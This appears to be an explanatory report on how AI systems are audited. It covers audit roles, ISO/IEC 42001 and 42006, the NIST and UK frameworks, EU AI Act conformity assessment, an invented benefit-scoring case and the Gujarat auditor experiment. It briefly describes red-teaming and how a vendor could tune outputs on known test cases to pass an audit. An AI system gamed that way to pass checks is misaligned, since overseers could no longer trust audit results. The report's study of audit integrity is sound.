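# Auditing AI systems used by government and industry: who audits, against what standards, and how findings reach regulators

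## What an AI audit is and who takes part

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against requirements written beforehand. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with those requirements and reports the result to a person or body that can act on it, such as a regulator, a customer or a board of directors. Governments and companies use AI systems to rank job applicants, flag suspicious benefit claims and read medical scans. People outside those organisations can rarely see how the systems work, so they depend on auditors to examine them.

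People audited automated systems before the term "AI audit" existed. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an early case. American Airlines started booking flights by computer in the 1960s and opened its program to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. During a congressional investigation, the airline's president defended this as the competitive reason for building the system, and regulators later wrote rules against it. Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms* in 2014, and *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) credits that article with starting the research field. Journalists and users supplied some of the best-known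 cases. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, rated Black defendants as riskier than white ones even after controlling for prior crimes. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023 (*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, 2026). In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one of them will bar unregistered auditors, from January 2029, from checking the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law.

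### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes general guidance on auditing. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Accountants put more weight on the reader. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, requires at least one intended user of the report besides the party responsible for the information under examination. Taken together, the two definitions give an audit six parts:

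- a subject, which can be a product, a process or a whole organisation;
- audit criteria, which the parties fix before the work starts so that the auditor knows what evidence to look for;
- evidence that someone else could verify, usually drawn from a sample because time and money run out;
- an auditor with some independence from the activity under audit;
- a conclusion, which the auditor reaches after weighing all the findings (a finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria);
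- a reader who can act on the conclusion.

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion warrants. Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different assurance if one read the company's promotional material and the other tested the system for a month.

Many people use "audit" more loosely than this. Mökander and colleagues distinguish a narrow meaning, testing a system's outputs for different inputs, from a broad one that includes the developer's processes and quality management. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the technical part and "assurance" for the technical and process parts together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed studies described as audits and found that few made clear who the auditor was or what qualified that person.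 Anyone who reads that a company "audited" its AI should therefore check which of the six parts were present.

### Evaluations, red-teaming, impact assessments and certificates

An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats evaluations as the tests that auditors run during an audit. For example, an evaluation might show that a tool rejects 30% of women and 20% of men. This result becomes an audit finding once the auditor compares it with a limit set in advance.

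Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers attack a system to make it fail. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming as coverage, a full view of the ways a system could do harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining it with other testing. This helps because a red team that finds no failures may not have thought of the attacks that would work.

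An impact assessment describes whom a system could affect, how badly, and what the organisation planning to use it will do about those effects. The organisation usually writes the assessment itself, before it starts using the system. An auditor can later check whether its predictions were correct.

Conformity assessment, a term from product regulation, means in law the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary, defines it more broadly as any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, and lists audits among the activities it can include. Certification is the written statement that a third party issues if the requirements are met. A maker that vouches for its own product issues a declaration instead. ISO/IEC adds that neither statement is on its own a legal guarantee.

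### First, second and third parties

Audits fall into three types, based on the auditor's relation to the subject. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, either directly or through a consultant whose work it controls. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a user or prospective user, such as a hospital that checks a supplier before buying its diagnostic software. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an organisation that does not build, sell or use the system.

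ISO/IEC gives regulators as an example of a second party when they protect consumers, but ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. If the test is who builds, sells or uses the system, a regulator is a third party, and so is a public audit office that examines another agency's software.

Internal auditors know the organisation and can see almost everything, but Mökander and colleagues point out that they may collude with coworkers, and that managers can ignore advice that threatens the business. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that organisations rarely share internal audit results with outsiders. External auditors are more credible but usually see less. Mökander and colleagues conclude that large language models need external audits, which work only if the developer cooperates. Closer cooperation gives auditors better evidence but also gives the developer more chances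 to influence the audit.

### The roles around an audit

The auditee is the organisation under examination. The audit client is whoever asks for the audit, which may be the auditee, a customer or a regulator. Standard-setters such as ISO write criteria that auditors can use, and legislators set other criteria in law. An accreditation body formally recognises that an auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial. In the European Union, member states also designate notified bodies to carry out conformity assessments that the law requires a third party to perform. California is setting up a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An IVO is an auditor that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks.

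A regulator can require an audit, receive the report and enforce the law afterwards. It can also audit a system with its own staff.

People affected by an AI system, such as job applicants or benefit claimants, have the weakest position in an audit. ICAEW counts three parties to an assurance engagement: the practitioner, the responsible party and the intended users of the report. Affected people are none of these unless someone names them as intended users. Their complaints can still start an audit, and their cases can serve as evidence.

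### What auditors examine and what they can see

Mökander and colleagues divide AI audits into three layers. A governance audit covers how an organisation develops software, assigns responsibilities and sets incentives for staff. A model audit covers the trained model before release, including its training data and test performance. An application audit covers a product built on the model, in the setting where people use it. The results from each layer inform the others. For example, a hospital's auditor who finds that a chatbot gives wrong doses would need the developer's records to learn whether anyone tested for that.

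Checking one layer and drawing conclusions about all of them is a common mistake. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an abstraction error. Davis and colleagues give the example of a study that claimed to audit melanoma classification systems but measured only the model's accuracy. A dermatologist who overrules the model, or trusts it too much, can change the result for the patient. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that good benchmarks for this interaction do not exist.

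Mökander and colleagues also distinguish compliance audits, in which auditors compare a system with fixed rules, from risk audits, in which they ask open-ended questions about how it could go wrong. A risk audit fits the six-part definition less neatly, since its criteria concern how well the organisation identifies and controls risks, but it can uncover dangers that no rule covers yet.

How much an auditor can learn depends on access.

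| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | What remains hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run test cases, compare groups, try to provoke failures | Why the system fails, and which component is at fault |
| White-box | Code, parameters and training data | Mount stronger attacks, trace faults to the data, look for hidden abilities | How people use the system at work |
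| Documents and staff | Manuals, internal test results, deployment records, interviews | Check decisions, safeguards and working habits | Whether the system behaves as the paperwork describes |

Writers define these kinds of access differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, group code, training data and documents under "outside-the-box" access, and use "grey-box" for partial access to the internals. They argue against relying on black-box access because there are far too many possible inputs to test, so the result depends on which ones the auditor chooses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system under audit. The two positions are compatible, since queries show what a system does and the other kinds of access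 help explain it.

Different auditors can have different levels of access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that general auditors read policies and personnel records while technical specialists examine model parameters in isolated rooms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines levels of access for outside evaluators of the most advanced models. The lowest level, black-box access with little information and time, supports only basic assurance.

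### An invented example: scoring benefit claims

Suppose a national benefits agency buys a tool that gives every new claim a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100. Claims that score above 80 go to an investigator, and the agency stops payment until the investigator finishes. The agency handles 200,000 claims a year. A law requires it to commission an outside audit and send the report to a regulator. The agency and the tool's vendor are both auditees, and the agency is also the audit client.

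The agency first chooses a firm and agrees on the scope. It could choose a firm known to be lenient, which is why rules on independence and payment matter. It could also set the scope too narrowly. If the contract covers only "the model", the firm won't examine the stopped payments, which cause much of the harm to honest claimants.

The agency, the firm and the regulator next set the criteria. The law requires the tool to be "fair" but doesn't define the word, and some definitions of fairness are incompatible, so somebody has to choose. The three agree that the share of claims the tool wrongly flags may be at most 1.5 times as high in one group as in another. They also want an estimate of how much fraud the tool misses. They set these criteria before seeing the results so that the agency can't pick whichever definition the tool happens to satisfy.

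The vendor then offers a test interface but refuses to show its training data, which it considers a trade secret. The interface might run a newer version of the system than the one the agency uses. A vendor that knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault, a risk Casper and colleagues describe. So the firm asks the agency for its logs of real scores and for interviews with investigators. After some weeks, the vendor lets two auditors read the training data at its offices.

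The logs cover a full year:

| Claimants | Claims | Flagged | Fraud found | Flagged, no fraud found | Wrongly flagged, as a share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 3,600 | 9.0% |
| Born in the country | 160,000 | 6,000 | 1,100 | 4,900 | 3.1% |
| All | 200,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 8,500 | 4.3% |

The rate for claimants born abroad is 2.9 times the other group's, over the limit of 1.5. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would have missed this difference.

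The logs contain nothing about missed fraud, because nobody investigated the 190,000 claims that the tool let through. The firm has investigators check 1,000 of these claims at random, and they find fraud in 20, or 2%. At that rate, the tool would have missed about 3,800 frauds across the year and caught 1,500 out of some 5,300, or 28%. Because the sample is small, the true number of missed frauds could be anywhere from roughly 2,000 to 6,000. The count of 1,500 may also be too high, because several investigators admit in interviews that they treat a high score as near proof, so some of those cases may be honest mistakes by claimants.

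The training data may explain the gap between the groups. The vendor trained the tool on records of past investigations, and for years the agency had sent its investigators mainly to districts where many immigrants live, so they recorded more fraud there. If the firm had had only black-box access, it would have reported the gap without this explanation, and the agency might have raised the threshold from 80 to 85 and left the skewed data in place.

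The firm sends a draft to the agency and the vendor so they can correct factual errors. The vendor asks it to replace "2.9 times" with "some variation". ISO advises auditors to report serious obstacles and unresolved disagreements, so the firm keeps the number, records the vendor's objection and mentions the weeks it spent waiting for the data. The regulator receives the full report, and the public receives a two-page summary. People may read "audited" as "approved". Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. The people who filed the 8,500 wrongly flagged claims may never hear of the report unless the agency is required to write to them.

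Two months later the vendor retrains the tool, and the audit's figures now describe a version that nobody uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every report to state the conditions under which it holds. The firm wrote that its conclusion lapses when the vendor retrains the tool. But unless the law or the contract requires someone to repeat the comparison, the agency can leave the new version unchecked until the next yearly audit.

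## The standards and legal requirements auditors measure against

In the invented benefits case, the agency, the audit firm and the regulator wrote their own limit on wrongful flags, but most auditors take their criteria from published standards and laws. These cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI work. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and a UK government toolkit cover how a team handles risk. The EU AI Act sets requirements for the AI system itself. An organisation can do well against one and badly against another, so readers of an audit report should first check which document the auditor used. Auditors can also take criteria from the US Government Accountability Office's framework for auditing federal agencies, and from the safety frameworks that companies building the most advanced models write for themselves.

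### How an organisation is run: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in late 2023. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation's processes and include no limit on how often a product may fail. An organisation that wants a certificate has to:

- decide which of its AI activities the management system covers;
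- adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it;
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society;
- choose controls from an annex, on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and justify any it leaves out;
- audit itself, have managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

The certifier's auditors read the policy and the risk assessments, interview the people named in them, and follow a few AI projects through the records. If the company's procedure requires a manager to approve every retrained model, the auditors might ask for the last ten approvals. Two missing approvals would be a nonconformity (an unmet requirement), and the company would have to correct it. Certifiers usually come back each year for a shorter check and repeat the full audit after three years.

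A pass means that the organisation has a working system for managing AI within the scope printed on the certificate, which may be a single department. The organisation sets its own objectives for its products, and the auditors check whether it pursues them.

Customers may expect more than a 42001 certificate provides. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, reported a survey in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. A 42001 certificate validates the company's processes but not the tools themselves. BSI also sells certification against 42001, so it has a commercial interest in demand for outside validation.

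### Rules for the certifiers: ISO/IEC 42006

Certifiers were issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before any international standard set requirements specifically for that work. BSI had already certified firms including KPMG Australia when ISO/IEC 42006, which sets those requirements, came out in July 2025. BSI warned at the time of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of UK firms offered AI assurance, many of them also AI developers, and qualified auditors were scarce.

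ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier must show that its auditors understand both AI and auditing, and that it is impartial towards its clients. An accreditation body checks this by reading the auditors' training records, the files of past audits and the certifier's rules on conflicts of interest. It may also watch an audit. If the certifier passes, customers have better reason to trust its certificates, although any single audit could still have missed something.

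*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that ISO/IEC 42006 governs impartiality but does not address auditors who use AI tools built on the same model as the client's system. Such tools tend to miss the same faults as the client's system. The standard also does not cover whether the client could have altered the evidence, so a certifier could meet every requirement and still base its conclusion on logs that the client was able to edit.

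### How a team handles risk: the NIST framework and the UK toolkit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its use is voluntary. The framework sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk the organisation will tolerate.
- **Map:** describe what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
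- **Measure:** test for those harms and track them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce first, and whether to launch or withdraw the system.

NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, so an organisation cannot formally pass. An auditor can still use it as criteria, and would ask for the organisation's written risk tolerance, list of affected groups, test results and record of who decided to launch. A favourable conclusion means the organisation looked for risks and made its decisions deliberately. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both follow the framework.

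The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September for the public sector, gives more detailed instructions. A team with technical, legal and operational staff works through questions in nine categories, including fairness, security and people's ability to contest a decision. It then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and multiplies the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, and 5 means above 80%. The team compares the result with the organisation's risk appetite, which the departmental board should ideally approve. It can then avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to a third party or accept it. The team records each risk, its scores and the action taken in a workbook, and reassesses the risks as the system changes.

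The result depends heavily on the first judgement of likelihood. Suppose the benefits agency gives an impact of 4 to the risk that its tool wrongly flags one group far more often than another. The risk scores 8 if the team thinks it unlikely (2, or 5% to 20%) and 16 if the team thinks it likely (4, or 50% to 80%). The toolkit recommends estimating likelihood from past data, tests of the model, expert judgement and trials, but notes that new AI projects lack past data. An auditor would ask why the team chose 2 and ask to see the trial results behind that choice.

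The toolkit is a self-assessment and does not lead to a certificate. Some of its suggested actions call for outside help, such as testing by people independent of the project team. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* criticizes the toolkit for not specifying how independent these testers must be. A team could record the action as done and lower its risk score even if the testers relied on the same family of models as the system under test.

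### What a system must do: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that requires third-party assessment under EU product law. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, hiring or deciding on public benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

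*Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, a European Commission text hosted by the financial trade association AFME, lists most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. The Act also requires risk management.

| Requirement | What the provider must do | Evidence an auditor would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Risk file, test results, reasons for accepting remaining risks |
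| Data governance | Use relevant, representative data and examine it for bias | Datasets, records of where they came from, bias tests |
| Documentation and logs | Keep a technical file and have the system record events automatically | The file, a sample of logs |
| Information for deployers | Supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | The instructions, interviews with users |
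| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | The interface, trials with the staff who use it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and keep to it | Test reports, results of simulated attacks |

The provider must also run a quality management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and report serious incidents afterwards. If the system passes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and may sell it across the EU. A pass covers one system with one intended purpose, so it is much more specific than a 42001 certificate. Most of the requirements set no numerical thresholds, so an "appropriate" level of accuracy could mean 80% or 99%, depending on the use.

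### The two conformity assessment procedures

Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the legal text, sets out three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
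3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match that documentation.

No outsider takes part. In the terms of an audit, this is a first-party audit with legal effect.

The other procedure, in Annex VII, brings in a notified body:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and hands over the documentation for its quality management system and for the AI system.
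2. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
4. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses with reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.
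6. It carries out periodic audits afterwards, and the provider must tell it about changes that could affect compliance.

At the fourth step of the stricter procedure, the notified body can also ask for white-box access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
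| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as education, hiring, benefits, policing and migration | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has accepted as matching the law, and common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* page says that a biometrics provider can choose its procedure only if it has applied these in full. *Article 43 conformity assessment*, a copy of the same provision, also says that the market surveillance authority, a public regulator, acts as the notified body for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

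A system can therefore be classed as high-risk without an outsider having checked it. Providers of hiring tools, exam-marking software and benefit-scoring tools assess their own systems. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirm that even manufacturers of regulated products can avoid assessment by a notified body where product law lets them rely on harmonised standards.

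### Why the rules start in 2027 and 2028

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council said the delay was mainly because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and because member states had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment systems. The Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would make compliance much more expensive without good cause.

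Systems already on the market get more time. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without a new assessment unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

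The Omnibus also allows bodies already notified under product laws, such as those for medical devices, to assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months after it took effect, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about half a year before the rules for such products apply. Bodies that want to continue after that will need designation under the AI Act, so a backlog of applications could leave manufacturers without an assessor.

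Until the new dates arrive, auditors can use the Act's requirements as voluntary criteria, and a hospital or bank can write them into a purchase contract.

### The state of the harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into specifications that an engineer can build to and an auditor can check. The European Commission requests them, and two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee of experts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each text and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system developed in line with the standard has a presumption of conformity, as the Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in 2024. Authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless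 they find evidence that it does not.

The standards are far behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their boards agreed in October 2025 on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed texts. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought this could undermine consensus.

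Only one standard is complete so far, EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to compliance with Article 17. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A week later, the European Parliament's researchers listed all the other standards as under development.

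Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that by July the draft standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation. Danish Standards expected consultations on the bias and data quality drafts to follow in September. An auditor of the benefits tool would need those two drafts most.

The delay affects biometric systems because no harmonised standard yet covers the requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation. If the high-risk rules applied today and the Commission had adopted no common specifications, every listed biometric system would need assessment by a notified body.

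People outside the standards committees have also questioned how they work. The European Ombudsman says it received a complaint after an exchange with the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the AI committee. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters for audits because these private committees decide in practice what much of the law requires.

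### The benefits tool judged against both

Suppose the vendor of the invented benefits tool holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier. The certifier's auditors found an AI policy, a named manager for the tool, and a risk assessment that mentions unfair treatment of claimants. The vendor had set a target of wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of all claims, and its records showed a rate of 4.3%. The auditors also found minutes of meetings where managers discussed the figure and ordered a review after a bad month. The certifier did its job properly when it passed the vendor.

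The 4.3% figure averages very different rates for claimants born abroad and everyone else. A good auditor might have asked why the vendor didn't set an objective for each group. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable, so the auditor would have had trouble calling the omission a nonconformity.

Under the AI Act, the first question is whether the tool is high-risk. Point 5(a) of Annex III, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes systems that determine whether beneficiaries are legitimately entitled to what they receive. The Commission excludes tools that only decide which official handles an application. Because a score above 80 also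 stops the payment, the vendor would have a weak case for arguing that its tool only sends claims to investigators. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud wouldn't help either, since it belongs to the separate point on credit scoring.

An auditor who then went through the requirements would find the following:

- **Data governance:** fail. The provider must examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps against them. The vendor never looked into the effect of training the tool on investigations concentrated in immigrant districts.
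- **Human oversight:** probably fail. The design should help the people in charge to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. Several investigators treated a high score as near proof. The agency shares the blame if it didn't train them.
- **Accuracy:** unclear. The tool caught about 28% of fraud, and the Act doesn't say whether that is enough. The vendor never measured missed fraud, so its instructions couldn't have told the agency.
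- **Logs:** pass. The tool recorded its scores for the whole year.

The tool fails under the Act because the vendor did not examine its data, and failing a single requirement is enough. The agreed limit of 1.5 is irrelevant because the Act contains no such number. The vendor's quality management system could also fail. BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with existing standards and found that neither ISO 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality standard, requires the regulatory compliance strategy that the Act does.

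The vendor may never learn any of this, because benefit tools go through internal control, in which the vendor judges its own documentation. If nobody had written down where the training records came from, it might sign the declaration in good faith. The vendor sold the tool before December 2027, so the requirements would bind it only after a significant change to the design, or in August 2030 at the latest. It did retrain the tool after the audit, but the recital on design changes doesn't mention retraining, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it counts as a significant change.

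### What the documents demand and what happens in practice

Standards and laws set out what a provider must do, who has to check it and by when. An auditor needs other evidence to establish whether anyone carried out these duties and whether doing so protected people. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* observes, for example, that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but does not require any protection that would reveal tampering. An auditor who finds logs can confirm that the provider met the requirement, but would have to compare them with another record, such as the agency's payment files, to learn whether they are true.

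No such evidence exists yet for the Act as a whole, because its high-risk rules do not apply before December 2027 and nobody has results from compulsory assessments under them. For now, claims about how well the two procedures work are predictions based on the legal text and on experience with other products.

### Whether the standards are ready for compulsory audits

Many companies and trade groups argue that governments should not require audits until better standards exist. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration collected their arguments in *Required Evaluations* (2024). HRPA, which commented on the use of AI in employment, said that there were no mature and accepted standards for evaluating bias. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association said that third-party audits were an immature way to detect bias. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost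 of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the law's only standard is "appropriate", two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

The EU's experience supports part of this objection, since its own legislators postponed the high-risk rules largely because the standards were missing.

NTIA acknowledged these arguments but favoured required evaluations where the risk warrants them. It said such evaluations provide a check on false claims and encourage people to develop better evaluation methods. One commenter said companies have little incentive to commission outside audits unless the law or a customer requires them. NTIA also listed ways to keep costs down, such as a central board for risk assessment standards and limits on the data an auditor can request.

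The record so far only partly supports the reply that audits help standards mature. Certification against 42001 began before 42006 existed, and the growing market gave standard-setters a reason to write rules for certifiers. This is consistent with the reply, but those audits were voluntary. In the EU, a legal deadline led to a standard for Article 17, but the other standards were still late, and the deadline pushed CEN and CENELEC into shortcuts that worried some of their own experts.

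The objection is strongest against audits that must pass or fail a system on a vague requirement, and weaker against audits that report a measurement. An auditor can measure how often the benefits tool wrongly flags each group even if no one has agreed how large a difference is acceptable, and the published figures would help people set a limit later. New York City similarly required employers to publish an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, but did not set a pass mark.

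## Who may audit, who pays, and what keeps an auditor independent

Published measurements are useful only if auditors report them honestly. The strongest evidence on how often auditors misreport, and what stops them, comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly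 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years, and the other 240 stayed in the old system. Under the new rules:

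- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

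The colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with a second measurement in both groups. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Most of the reported readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

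The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations below those of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

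The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report, and they were the ones that reduced their pollution.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell from the experiment which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

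Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in who audits whom. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policy, describes this change in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It reports a 28% fall in emissions during the experiment, using a different measure from the original article.

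### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, though they caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. The conflict does exist in AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* reports that the auditee pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today. An audit firm that wants to be hired again has the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor in Gujarat had.

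Rechecking an AI audit is harder than rechecking a factory chimney's emissions. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so two competent people should get similar readings. In the invented benefits case, a second firm could repeat the comparison of wrongful flags from the same logs and should get the same rates. But it couldn't repeat a red-teaming exercise and expect the same results, because two good red teams would try different attacks. The vendor might also have retrained the tool since the first audit. A recheck scheme for AI would need vendors to keep the version the first auditor tested, and it could pay auditors for accuracy only on tests that have a right answer.

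Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year, and more auditors wanted to join the scheme than it could take. Qualified AI auditors are scarcer, and each would need time to learn an unfamiliar system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as it probably is in most AI audits.

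The effect on emissions may be the result that carries over least to AI audits. Gujarat's regulator had cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. If no authority penalises a company for what an AI audit finds, the company has less reason to change after an honest report.

### When public bodies do the auditing themselves

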